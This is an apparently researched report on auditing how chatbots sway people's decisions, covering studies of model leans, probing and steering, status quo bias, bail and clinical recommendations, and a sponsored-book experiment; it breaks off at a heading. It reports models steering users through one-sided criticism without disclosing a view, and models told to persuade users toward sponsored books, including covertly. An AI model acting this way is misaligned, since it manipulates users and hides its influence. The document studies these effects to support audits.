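Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, compared these kinds of request directly, using the same models and the same questions. They wrote or adapted 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers. Fifty were about public policy (whether governments should cancel student debt), 50 were moral dilemmas, 50 concerned social conventions, 50 concerned choices in software engineering, and 20 asked how far people should trust AI. The researchers put each question to six models in four ways, always in a fresh conversation:

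- **Forced choice.** The model must pick one of the two answers. The researchers repeated this six times and treated the result as the model's own position.
- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans toward one answer and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally, again leans toward one answer and wants the same help.

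In the last three framings, the researchers requested or leaned toward each answer in turn, which gave a matched pair. Two AI judges scored every reply from −4 to +4 without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then set the signs so that positive scores favour the answer that the model had picked in the forced choice. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans toward the model's pick, and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Two numbers summarise the pair:

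**m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2  and  d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2**

The *own influence*, m, measures how far the replies favour the model's pick whichever way the user leans. The *ask influence*, d, measures how far they follow the user. Suppose a model picks "cancel student debt", and its replies score +3 when the user favours cancelling and −1 when the user opposes it. Then m is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and d is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The replies average one point toward cancelling and shift two points from there in whichever direction the user leans. A model that always backed the user as strongly as possible would have m = 0 and d = 4, and one that always backed its own pick as strongly as possible would have m = 4 and d = 0.

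All six models argued either side almost perfectly on request. In the advocacy framing, d averaged 3.87 and m was near zero, so all of them would do well on a test like Anthropic's. When the user wanted help thinking instead of an argument for one side, the models followed the user less and favoured their own picks more. When the decision was also the user's own, d fell by another half a point on average and m stayed about the same.

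The models differed most visibly on public policy, although they favoured their own picks less there than in any other domain. These are the results for the hypothetical framing:

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
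| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Replies from Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported the user's existing view. Grok's replies favoured its own picks most strongly, and all six of its replies on student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but its averages are more mixed. Adding and subtracting m and d gives a mean score of 2.93 for users who leaned toward Grok's pick and 0.11 for those who leaned against it. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, the 0.11 must be an average of replies that opposed the user on some questions and agreed on others.

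Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse look alike in the table because both usually reached no verdict. But when the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the public-policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. An auditor who looked only at the advice would miss this difference, which could start to matter if an update made Muse more willing to give verdicts.

Every model favoured its own picks more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. Developers publish tests of political bias, but Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable test for moral advice.

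### One-sided criticism and disclosure

A model can favour its own pick without stating a preference, by criticising only the alternative. Two AI classifiers checked the hypothetical replies for this. They found that 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position when the user leaned against the model's pick, compared with 16% when the user leaned toward it. The gap was wider for one-sided praise of the answer the user had not chosen, at 36% compared with 4%.

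Claude Sonnet 5, for example, picked a monorepo (one shared store for all of a team's code) over several separate repositories. It told a user who preferred separate repositories that the preference deserved "more scrutiny than it might be getting" and explained why they suit small teams badly. It made a similar-sounding offer to test the idea to a user who preferred the monorepo, but then gave mainly reasons in its favour. Each reply looks like careful, neutral help to the user who receives it, so the lean is visible only when the two replies are compared.

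Among the replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. Sonnet stated its own view in 42% of such replies, GPT in 9%, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. Users could still see the disagreement in some of the replies that make up the 85%. A flat "No" from Grok, for example, is counted there because Grok presents it as a verdict on the question and not as its own opinion.

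### Finding the pick inside the model

Three of the six models have published weights, so the researchers could examine their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the user's stated lean matched the model's forced choice. The probe performed above chance in all three models and every framing. Ministral's replies on public policy followed the user almost completely, but the probe still identified the model's own pick with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A probe trained on one framing also worked on the others, even on advocacy prompts, where the replies showed almost no trace of the pick.

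A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers averaged the activations for prompts that matched the model's pick, did the same for prompts that opposed it, and took the difference as a direction. They then *steered* the model against its pick by pushing its activations along this direction while it read the prompt and wrote the reply. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from +1.29, in favour of its pick, to −1.76, against it. Ministral's advice also reversed, but Muse's barely moved. An equally strong push in a random direction had little effect. In the advocacy framing, all three models still argued the side the user had requested when steered.

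At full strength, the steering push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, and the researchers excluded those. A push half as strong left 96% of replies intact and moved the advice in the same direction, which is better evidence. Deleting the direction from the activations changed nothing. Pradhan and colleagues think the model may store the same information in several places. If so, the experiment shows that a push along this direction can change the advice, but not that the model's ordinary advice depends on that direction. Only the developers could run the experiment on Grok, GPT or Claude, since their weights are not public.

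### A lean toward existing plans

Some leans are unrelated to political sides, such as *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever already exists. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested 11 models for this bias. They wrote more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related public policy, and put each one to at least six of the models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026).

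The controlled part of ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) used public-policy questions. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In the matching prompt, the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and ran each with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 answers from six models. On average, the models approved existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. These averages cover six of the study's 11 models and about half of its 55,000 prompts.

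In the study, approval was about twice as likely for existing plans (70% divided by 34%). *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) says models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course, but 7.5 is the study's odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that also accounts for differences between chatbots and scenarios.

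Results outside public policy were weaker. The models were more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this finding tentative. They found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating. A bias in answers to one kind of question may not appear in another, so the 70% and 34% figures don't support a general claim that chatbots favour the status quo.

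### Separating who the user is from what the user does

Matched prompts work well when each conversation starts afresh. But many services also adapt to a person's profile and history, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old see different recommendations, the cause may be their ages or what each has clicked on. Comparing real users doesn't separate these causes, because older and younger people tend to behave differently.

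Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated them with artificial accounts. An AI agent runs each account according to a written persona, which sets its political views and how it reacts to posts. Several accounts share one persona but show the platform different profiles. Let Y be an outcome such as the share of political posts in the feed, s the profile that the platform sees, and b the persona's rule for behaving. The effect of changing the profile from s₀ to s₁ is

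**E[Y | s₁, b] − E[Y | s₀, b]**

where E is the average over accounts. Because b is the same in both terms, the difference comes from the profile. In a comparison of real users, b would change along with s. To measure the response to behaviour instead, an auditor would fix s and vary b. The accounts' actual clicks can still diverge, since a different feed gives the agent different posts to react to, and the estimate includes that feedback.

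In one experiment, researchers ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the US election in November 2024. They used 14 personas and randomly assigned each account either a baseline profile or one with a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all personas, changing the profile made little detectable difference. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance, and they went in different directions. For example, the same change of age could increase one kind of content for one persona and reduce it for another, so the average hid both effects. The experiment tested a social media feed, but its design could also apply to chatbots that remember their users.

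### How reliable the scores are

Nearly all of these studies rely on AI judges, because people could not read tens of thousands of replies. The judges agree closely with each other. The two that Pradhan and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.98, and Anthropic found that its main grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But judges that agree can still share the same mistakes, and Pradhan and colleagues had no human ratings to check theirs against.

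Two judges can also interpret the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user asked, or when one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave those pairs lower scores. Differences in persuasiveness are more important to catch when the concern is how advice affects people's decisions.

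The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families on three sets of moral questions, each with two options. The researchers asked each question without a cue, then with a short cue toward one option, typically a sentence stating that the user preferred it, and then with the matching cue toward the other. The cues moved the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the original prompts moved them by 1 to 3 points. In an extreme case, one sentence moved a choice rate from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which option it favoured.

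These cues also revealed leans that the plain prompts had missed. In two of the three sets, about 40% of the cases that looked neutral without a cue were easier to push one way than the other. In the same two sets, between a tenth and a fifth of the significant effects went against the cue. An audit that uses one wording can therefore miss a lean that would be noticeable in real conversations, where people often reveal what they want to hear. Pradhan and colleagues used a single English template for each framing and do not know how well their results would hold with different wording.

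Some apparent leans come from how a question is worded. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that tended to answer "no" to moral questions regardless of what "no" meant. In the wind-turbine pair, a model with that habit would reject both the pause and its repeal, which would look like a preference for the status quo. An auditor can distinguish the habit from the preference by also asking whether to keep the pause, so that "yes" favours the existing plan.

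A test that leaves out web search, as OpenAI's does, can miss part of a model's lean, because search results can tilt an answer even if the model treats every source alike. In Convovo's study, according to Bot Mutiny, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races.

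### What counts as neutral

A lean is a distance from some neutral point, and researchers disagree about where that point is. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". On public policy, Ministral's own influence is close to zero because it strengthens whatever the user already believes. That score makes it look neutral, but OpenAI counts amplifying the user's stance as a form of bias. Muse also scores close to zero, because it declines to reach a verdict, which a user who wanted a recommendation might find unhelpful.

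Different baselines can give opposite results. The University of Waterloo reports that the models its researchers tested recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them, in both Canada and Norway. Measured against sales, the models lean against electric cars. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared the environmental attitudes of 31 models with people's. A model could easily express greener attitudes than most people and still recommend electric cars less often than people buy them.

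Matched prompts avoid part of this problem, because the auditor does not need to know the right answer, only that the changed feature shouldn't affect it. That assumption is safe for a swapped brand name but more doubtful for existing plans, since repealing a plan can have downsides that never introducing it would not have. Wynes says that favouring the status quo may be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice. High own influence isn't always a fault either. In one moral dilemma from the study by Pradhan and colleagues, an executive could secretly use a competitor's confidential information. Claude Sonnet 5 argued against it even when the user leaned toward it, and few people would prefer a model that followed the user.

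An auditor can detect a behavioural shift without settling the dispute over m's neutral value by using the old version of the model as the baseline. Suppose m on a fixed set of pension questions rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after an update. If both versions make the same forced choices, the advice has moved toward those choices. The auditor needs to check the forced choices because an update can change them too. If the model switched its pick from fund A to fund B, m could stay at 0.6 while the advice reversed.

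These audits do not measure how people respond to a reply, so a rise of 0.4 on a judge's scale does not correspond to a fixed change in people's decisions. Pradhan and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's advice changed people's judgments even when they knew it came from a machine, but also one in which the effect of ordinary conversation could be too small to detect. Replies that follow the user's own view may leave the decision unchanged but make the person more confident in it, and a count of decisions would not record that added confidence.

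## How the wording of a recommendation changes decisions

Two versions of a model can give the same assessment of a case in different words. One version's output might include only a low risk rating, while the other's also includes a recommended action. To measure how this difference affects people's decisions, researchers need cases where the wording changes but the underlying information stays the same. Such cases are rare outside experiments, but a change in Kentucky in 2011 came close, when judges who already had access to risk predictions about defendants began to receive recommendations as well.

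### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for the defendant's release before trial. The judge may require a deposit, known as money bail, and defendants who cannot pay it stay in jail. In Kentucky, a court official described each case to the judge by telephone, and the judge decided within minutes. The description could include a risk level, which the official calculated from a checklist of 12 questions (reproduced in *Who decides?*, McKay, 2025). For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the total.

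In June 2011, a state law took effect that recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used records of about 131,000 cases to estimate the effect. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead because other things may have changed at the same time as the law, so Albright used a *difference-in-differences* design. This subtracts the change among cases that received no recommendation from the change among cases that did. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, from a starting rate of 31%. The design assumes that the two groups would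 otherwise have followed parallel trends. They did so before the law, but the data cover less than three months before it.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Defendants who scored 13 received a recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, although their predicted risks were almost the same. The risk label also changed from moderate to high at the cut-off, and previous felony convictions became more common. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in release rates at the cut-off before and after the law and subtracted the first from the second. The gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it, which leaves 6.2 percentage points as the estimated effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

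The law complicated this estimate by requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing a risk level for the first time. To find out how often judges had used the levels before, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). The effect of the recommendation, R, is then

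**R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L**

where L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", in percentage points. L can be at most 8.1, because the label produced no more than the whole 6.5-point jump before the law, and did so in only 80% of cases (6.5 / 0.80). R therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. These bounds treat the estimates behind them as exact, although the ones from before the law are noisy.

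A further check covered people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The label "low risk" gave a judge almost no new information about them, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Why a recommendation might change a judge's mind

A judge's mistakes are not equally visible. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

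**c(detention) / c(misconduct) < P(misconduct) / P(detention)**

The left side contains the judge's personal losses from jailing someone and from releasing someone who then reoffends or misses a court date. The right side contains the probability of such misconduct after release without money bail, and the probability that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail.

If a recommendation only conveyed a prediction, judges who already knew the risk level would have had no reason to change their decisions. But if it also lets judges share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature, they have less to lose from misconduct. The left side of the inequality rises, and fewer cases meet the condition for money bail. The results fit this second explanation, but Albright could not observe blame directly. Judges may also have treated a recommendation written into state law almost as an instruction.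 A chatbot has no such authority, so the 30% to 40% figure does not predict how people would respond to one.

The choice of cut-off was separate from the predictions. Before the law, 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges released only 32% without money bail. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, whereas a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. An AI supplier could also move a cut-off, and a test of the model's predictions would not detect the change.

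Judges could also disagree with the recommendation, and about half of low- and moderate-risk defendants still did not get release without money bail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, since some defendants who no longer had to pay would otherwise have paid and gone home. In earlier slides on the study, Albright reported that judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, because of differences in scores. The actual gap was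 9.3 points.

### Prescriptive and descriptive advice

The Kentucky law added *prescriptive advice*, which names an action to take, to *descriptive advice*, which reports only a fact or a risk. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight call summaries from a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

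One group decided without AI. The other groups received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers produced the bias by training the model on just 2,000 short sentences. Half of the groups with AI saw prescriptive advice ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). The other half saw a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence") in exactly the cases where the model would have recommended calling the police.

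Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias. These are the odds ratios for calling the police among participants who received advice from the biased model, where 1 means no effect:

| | Clinicians, recommendation | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, recommendation | Non-experts, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is African-American | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| The man is Muslim | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
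| The model suggests the police | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

All the effects of recommendations were statistically significant, and none of the effects of flags were. The bottom row measures how far participants followed the model. If clinicians would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55%, an adherence of 25 percentage points. Medical training gave little protection against the biased recommendations.

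Adam and colleagues suggest that a flag leaves people room to judge for themselves what to do. Participants took almost no notice of the biased flags, so their decisions stayed unbiased (bottom row). But people may also ignore good advice when it comes as a flag. Non-experts did not detectably follow the unbiased model's flags either, though clinicians did to some extent (odds ratio 1.57). The researchers think clinicians may have dismissed the biased model's flags because the flags appeared unreasonably often.

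The evidence that flags reduced adherence is stronger than the evidence that they removed racial bias. For clinicians, the 95% confidence intervals for adherence do not overlap (1.81 to 4.40 with recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 with flags). The intervals for the effect of race overlap heavily (1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags), so some bias may have remained. The two formats also differed in more than wording, because when the model did not predict violence, the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation to send medical help, while the descriptive groups saw no flag.

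Changing a model's wording from descriptive to prescriptive could affect decisions more than changing how often it favours an option. Suppose two versions of a model each favour option A in 55% of their answers, and 40% of people choose A when the model does not favour it. When the old version favours A, it describes A's advantages, and 50% of people choose A. When the new version favours A, it tells people to choose it, and 70% do. The overall share choosing A would then rise from 45.5% to 56.5%, but counting how often each version favours A would not reveal the change.

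### Contrary results from experiments with doctors

Descriptive wording does not always lead to better decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI system ranked the possible treatments by predicted risk of death, and the researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the top-ranked treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

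Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when an AI showed them a single recommendation, 47.9% when it showed options to consider, and 42.9% when it showed options to avoid, compared with 47.1% without AI. The difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, but none of the three displays differed significantly from having no AI.

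Physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen the optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Those who saw a recommendation chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it. But when the recommendation was bad, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid or a slightly lower dose. These adjusted plans were usually much better than more distant ones. The options to avoid were less helpful. When they wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

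This does not directly contradict Adam and colleagues, because the three displays contained different information. A physician who saw the worst-ranked treatments did not learn which one ranked best. The studies also measured different things. Wording that makes people follow advice more can spread a bias in one setting and help people reconsider a decision in another. In both studies, naming an action strongly influenced what people decided.

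*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller study that kept the information more constant. In it, 35 medical providers worked through 12 simulated trauma cases. For some cases the display summarised the patient's data, and for others it also recommended whether to give blood or operate on the brain. Providers made more correct decisions with both the summary and the recommendation than with no AI. The difference between having both and having the summary alone was not significant, but with only 35 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

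### Adding reasons to a recommendation

A model can also change its explanation while keeping the same recommendation. In the pension experiment, Choi and colleagues showed half the participants only the recommended percentages, and showed the other half the percentages with a short paragraph on how the portfolio balanced higher returns against stability. The paragraph had no detectable effect on the final portfolios or on how much of the recommendation people adopted.

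*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found the same with 86 intensive care doctors. When an AI system suggested doses, the doctors' fluid prescriptions differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 millilitres per hour. When the system also listed the patient details that had most affected its suggestion, the difference was 85 millilitres per hour. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the suggestions more closely, so asking people how much an explanation influenced them is a poor way to measure its influence.

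In both experiments, every version of the advice already specified what to do, so the explanations may have had little to add. The explanations were also brief. A long conversation gives a model more opportunity to argue, but even that may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donations did not differ between the groups. An audit that scores replies for how convincing they seem could therefore report a large shift when decisions have not changed.

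### The framing effect

Wording can also affect decisions when there is no recommendation. In the *framing effect*, people choose differently between the same options depending on whether the descriptions emphasise gains or losses. *CogBias* (2026) cites the best-known example, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Most people prefer the certain result when they are told that 200 people will be saved, but prefer the gamble when the same result is described as 400 people dying. Later reviews found the effect to be robust and of moderate size.

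Framing also affects decisions when a chatbot presents the choice. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave 1,648 people classic decision problems through a chatbot. One problem described the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. Before each problem, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of several musicians' fees and ratings. Participants showed both the framing effect and a preference for the status quo, and the more demanding conversation strengthened these biases for some problems. The same wording may therefore have more influence late in a complicated exchange than in reply to a single question.

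Models often change the tone of what they summarise. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each text as positive, neutral or negative, and 21.86% of the summaries fell into a different class from the original. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, such as a neutral summary of a favourable review, and outright reversals were rare. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that a change of tone affects readers. The classic experiments make that plausible, but they compare wordings that psychologists designed to have opposite effects, and making a summary slightly less favourable than the review is a much smaller change.

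### Rhetorical misalignment

Cheng and colleagues tried to express the harm from wording as a loss of value. They use the term *rhetorical misalignment* for cases where an AI model's wording leads people to worse decisions than its information would support. Their definition applies to a choice between a risky action, such as a treatment, and a safe default. The payoff is positive if the treatment works, negative if it fails and zero if the doctor withholds it. The *rational benchmark*, R*, is the average payoff of someone who draws the correct conclusions from the information in the model's message and picks the best action. The *realised payoff*, R, is what people actually get after reading the message.

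**Loss from rhetorical misalignment = R\* − R**

For example, suppose that a treatment works for 70% of patients, and that a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and no treatment 0. A rational doctor would treat everyone, for an average payoff of 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). If a message that emphasizes the failures leads doctors to withhold the treatment from a random quarter of patients, the average falls by 0.1 to 0.3. The message would still be useful if doctors who had not read it would have treated only half of their patients, for an average of 0.2.

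People can fall short of the rational benchmark for reasons unrelated to wording, such as haste or a lack of medical knowledge. To attribute a loss to wording, a researcher has to compare payoffs under two wordings of the same information. Such pairs are hard to write. Cheng and colleagues illustrate framing with "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects", but a patient can fail to improve without suffering an adverse effect. The first statement is equivalent to "30% of patients do not improve".

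Their human study, in which 162 people answered medical questions before and after reading an AI analysis, did not make this comparison. On average across the eight models that wrote the analyses, participants changed 27.58% of their answers, and their accuracy rose by almost 12 points. Changes from right to wrong averaged 2.81%, ranging from none with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small variant of Llama 3.1.

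The study cannot separate the effect of wording from that of content, and content also affected participants' answers. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model's answer was wrong, compared with 5.6% when the model's answer was right.

Participants' explanations provide some evidence about the effect of wording. In one case, a patient had earwax but could hear well. The AI analysis suggested that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss, and a participant who had chosen correctly changed their answer because of that possibility. But the most common explanation, in 58.9% of the cases the researchers classified, was that the participant regarded the AI as a reliable or expert source. Such trust could have had the same effect whatever the wording.

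### Simulated decision-makers

To hold the information constant, Cheng and colleagues replaced the people with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They compiled neutrally worded facts for each of 363 questions, and each of the eight models then wrote an analysis from the same facts. DeepSeek read every analysis twice, once as a "rational" reader told to reason by Bayes' rule and once as a "behavioural" reader told to show six common biases, such as anchoring on the first thing it read. They measured rhetorical misalignment as the difference in accuracy between the two readers.

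The difference was less than one percentage point for the five larger models and between 3.0 and 6.4 points for the three small ones. When the models chose their own facts as well as their wording, the difference for GPT-5.1 rose from 0.6 to 3.0 points.

These figures may not isolate the effect of wording, even for the simulated readers. The rational reader's accuracy ranged from 93.6% with Gemini's analyses to 74.9% with those of a small Llama variant, but it should have been about the same with all of them if they had conveyed the same information. The small models probably omitted or distorted some facts, so part of the measured difference could come from content.

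It is also unclear how closely the behavioural reader resembles a person. Its biases came from its instructions, so its errors show how a model acts out a list of biases. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 60 simplified problems, each in a neutral wording and in six wordings designed to trigger particular biases. Another model judged that the behavioural reader showed the targeted bias in 91% of neutral cases and in 92% to 94% of the others, so the wording hardly changed the rate. The rational reader also showed bias in 87% of the neutral cases. The researchers point out that the two readers differed more under the biased wordings, but mainly because the rational reader's rate fell.

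A better check is to compare simulated decisions with those of real people who saw the same words. Pilli and Nallur asked several language models to predict each participant's choices from their demographic details and earlier conversation. The predictions reproduced the overall biases, including the stronger effects after a demanding conversation, but their accuracy varied by problem. Models from the GPT-4 family matched people better than the newer GPT-5 did, so a more capable model does not necessarily simulate people better. The problems were also adapted from famous experiments that the models had probably encountered in training, so accurate predictions on them may not carry over to new kinds of advice.

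Simulated readers make it practical to screen thousands of replies for wordings worth testing with people. They cannot replace those tests, because they may respond more or less strongly than people do. *CogBias* cites studies in which language models showed framing effects comparable to people's, and sometimes stronger ones after training to follow instructions. Also, if an auditor uses a hosted model as the simulated reader to compare two versions of a chatbot on different dates, an unannounced update to that model could look like a change in the chatbot's influence.

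## How the choice of options to promote changes decisions

In most of the experiments on wording, people chose between options that the researchers had set in advance. But someone who asks a chatbot for a good novel also relies on it to pick a few books out of thousands.

### How a conversational model steers a choice

A shopping assistant typically turns a request into a search of a catalogue, selects some of the results, puts them in order and writes a few sentences about each. It can favour a product at every step. The chance that a user chooses product j is

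**P(choose j) = P(j appears) × P(choose j | j appears)**

where the second factor depends on j's position and on what the model writes about j and its rivals. Suppose an assistant includes a certain pension fund in 10% of its lists, and 20% of the people who see the fund choose it. Then 2% of all users choose it. If an update puts the fund in 15% of lists, that share rises to 3%, although people respond to the fund exactly as before. A reply gives no sign of which funds it left out. A model can also list a fund but omit the best reason to choose it, such as a low fee.

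*The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, in which the researchers randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user. Recommending a film increased viewing by more than simply making users aware of it could explain, apparently because the recommendation also changed what they believed about the film. Chatbots have more scope to change beliefs because they can describe each option at length and adapt the description to the user.

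### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separated the effect of position from the effect of description. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", meaning the shop promoted them.

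One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the assistant's searches returned five books, one of them sponsored. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book if promotion had no effect.

| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
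|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them first on each page of results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | Put them first in the assistant's list, with their original descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Told the model to persuade users to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled | Added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed | Told the model to persuade users without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

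The search and placement groups both saw sponsored books first, and nothing else promoted those books. The 4.4-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it is not clear that position has more influence in a conversation than in search. A modest effect is still possible, because with about 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 10 points. Position probably had some influence in the chat, since the 26.8% figure there is significantly above the 20% expected by chance.

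Changing the descriptions had a much larger effect than changing the books' position. The persuasion group used the same interface as the placement group, but the instructions given to the model raised the selection rate by another 34 percentage points. Position had added about a fifth of that to the 20% baseline. An auditor who recorded only which books appeared and in what order would have missed most of the steering.

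Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. Each model had only about 80 participants per group, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

### What the models wrote

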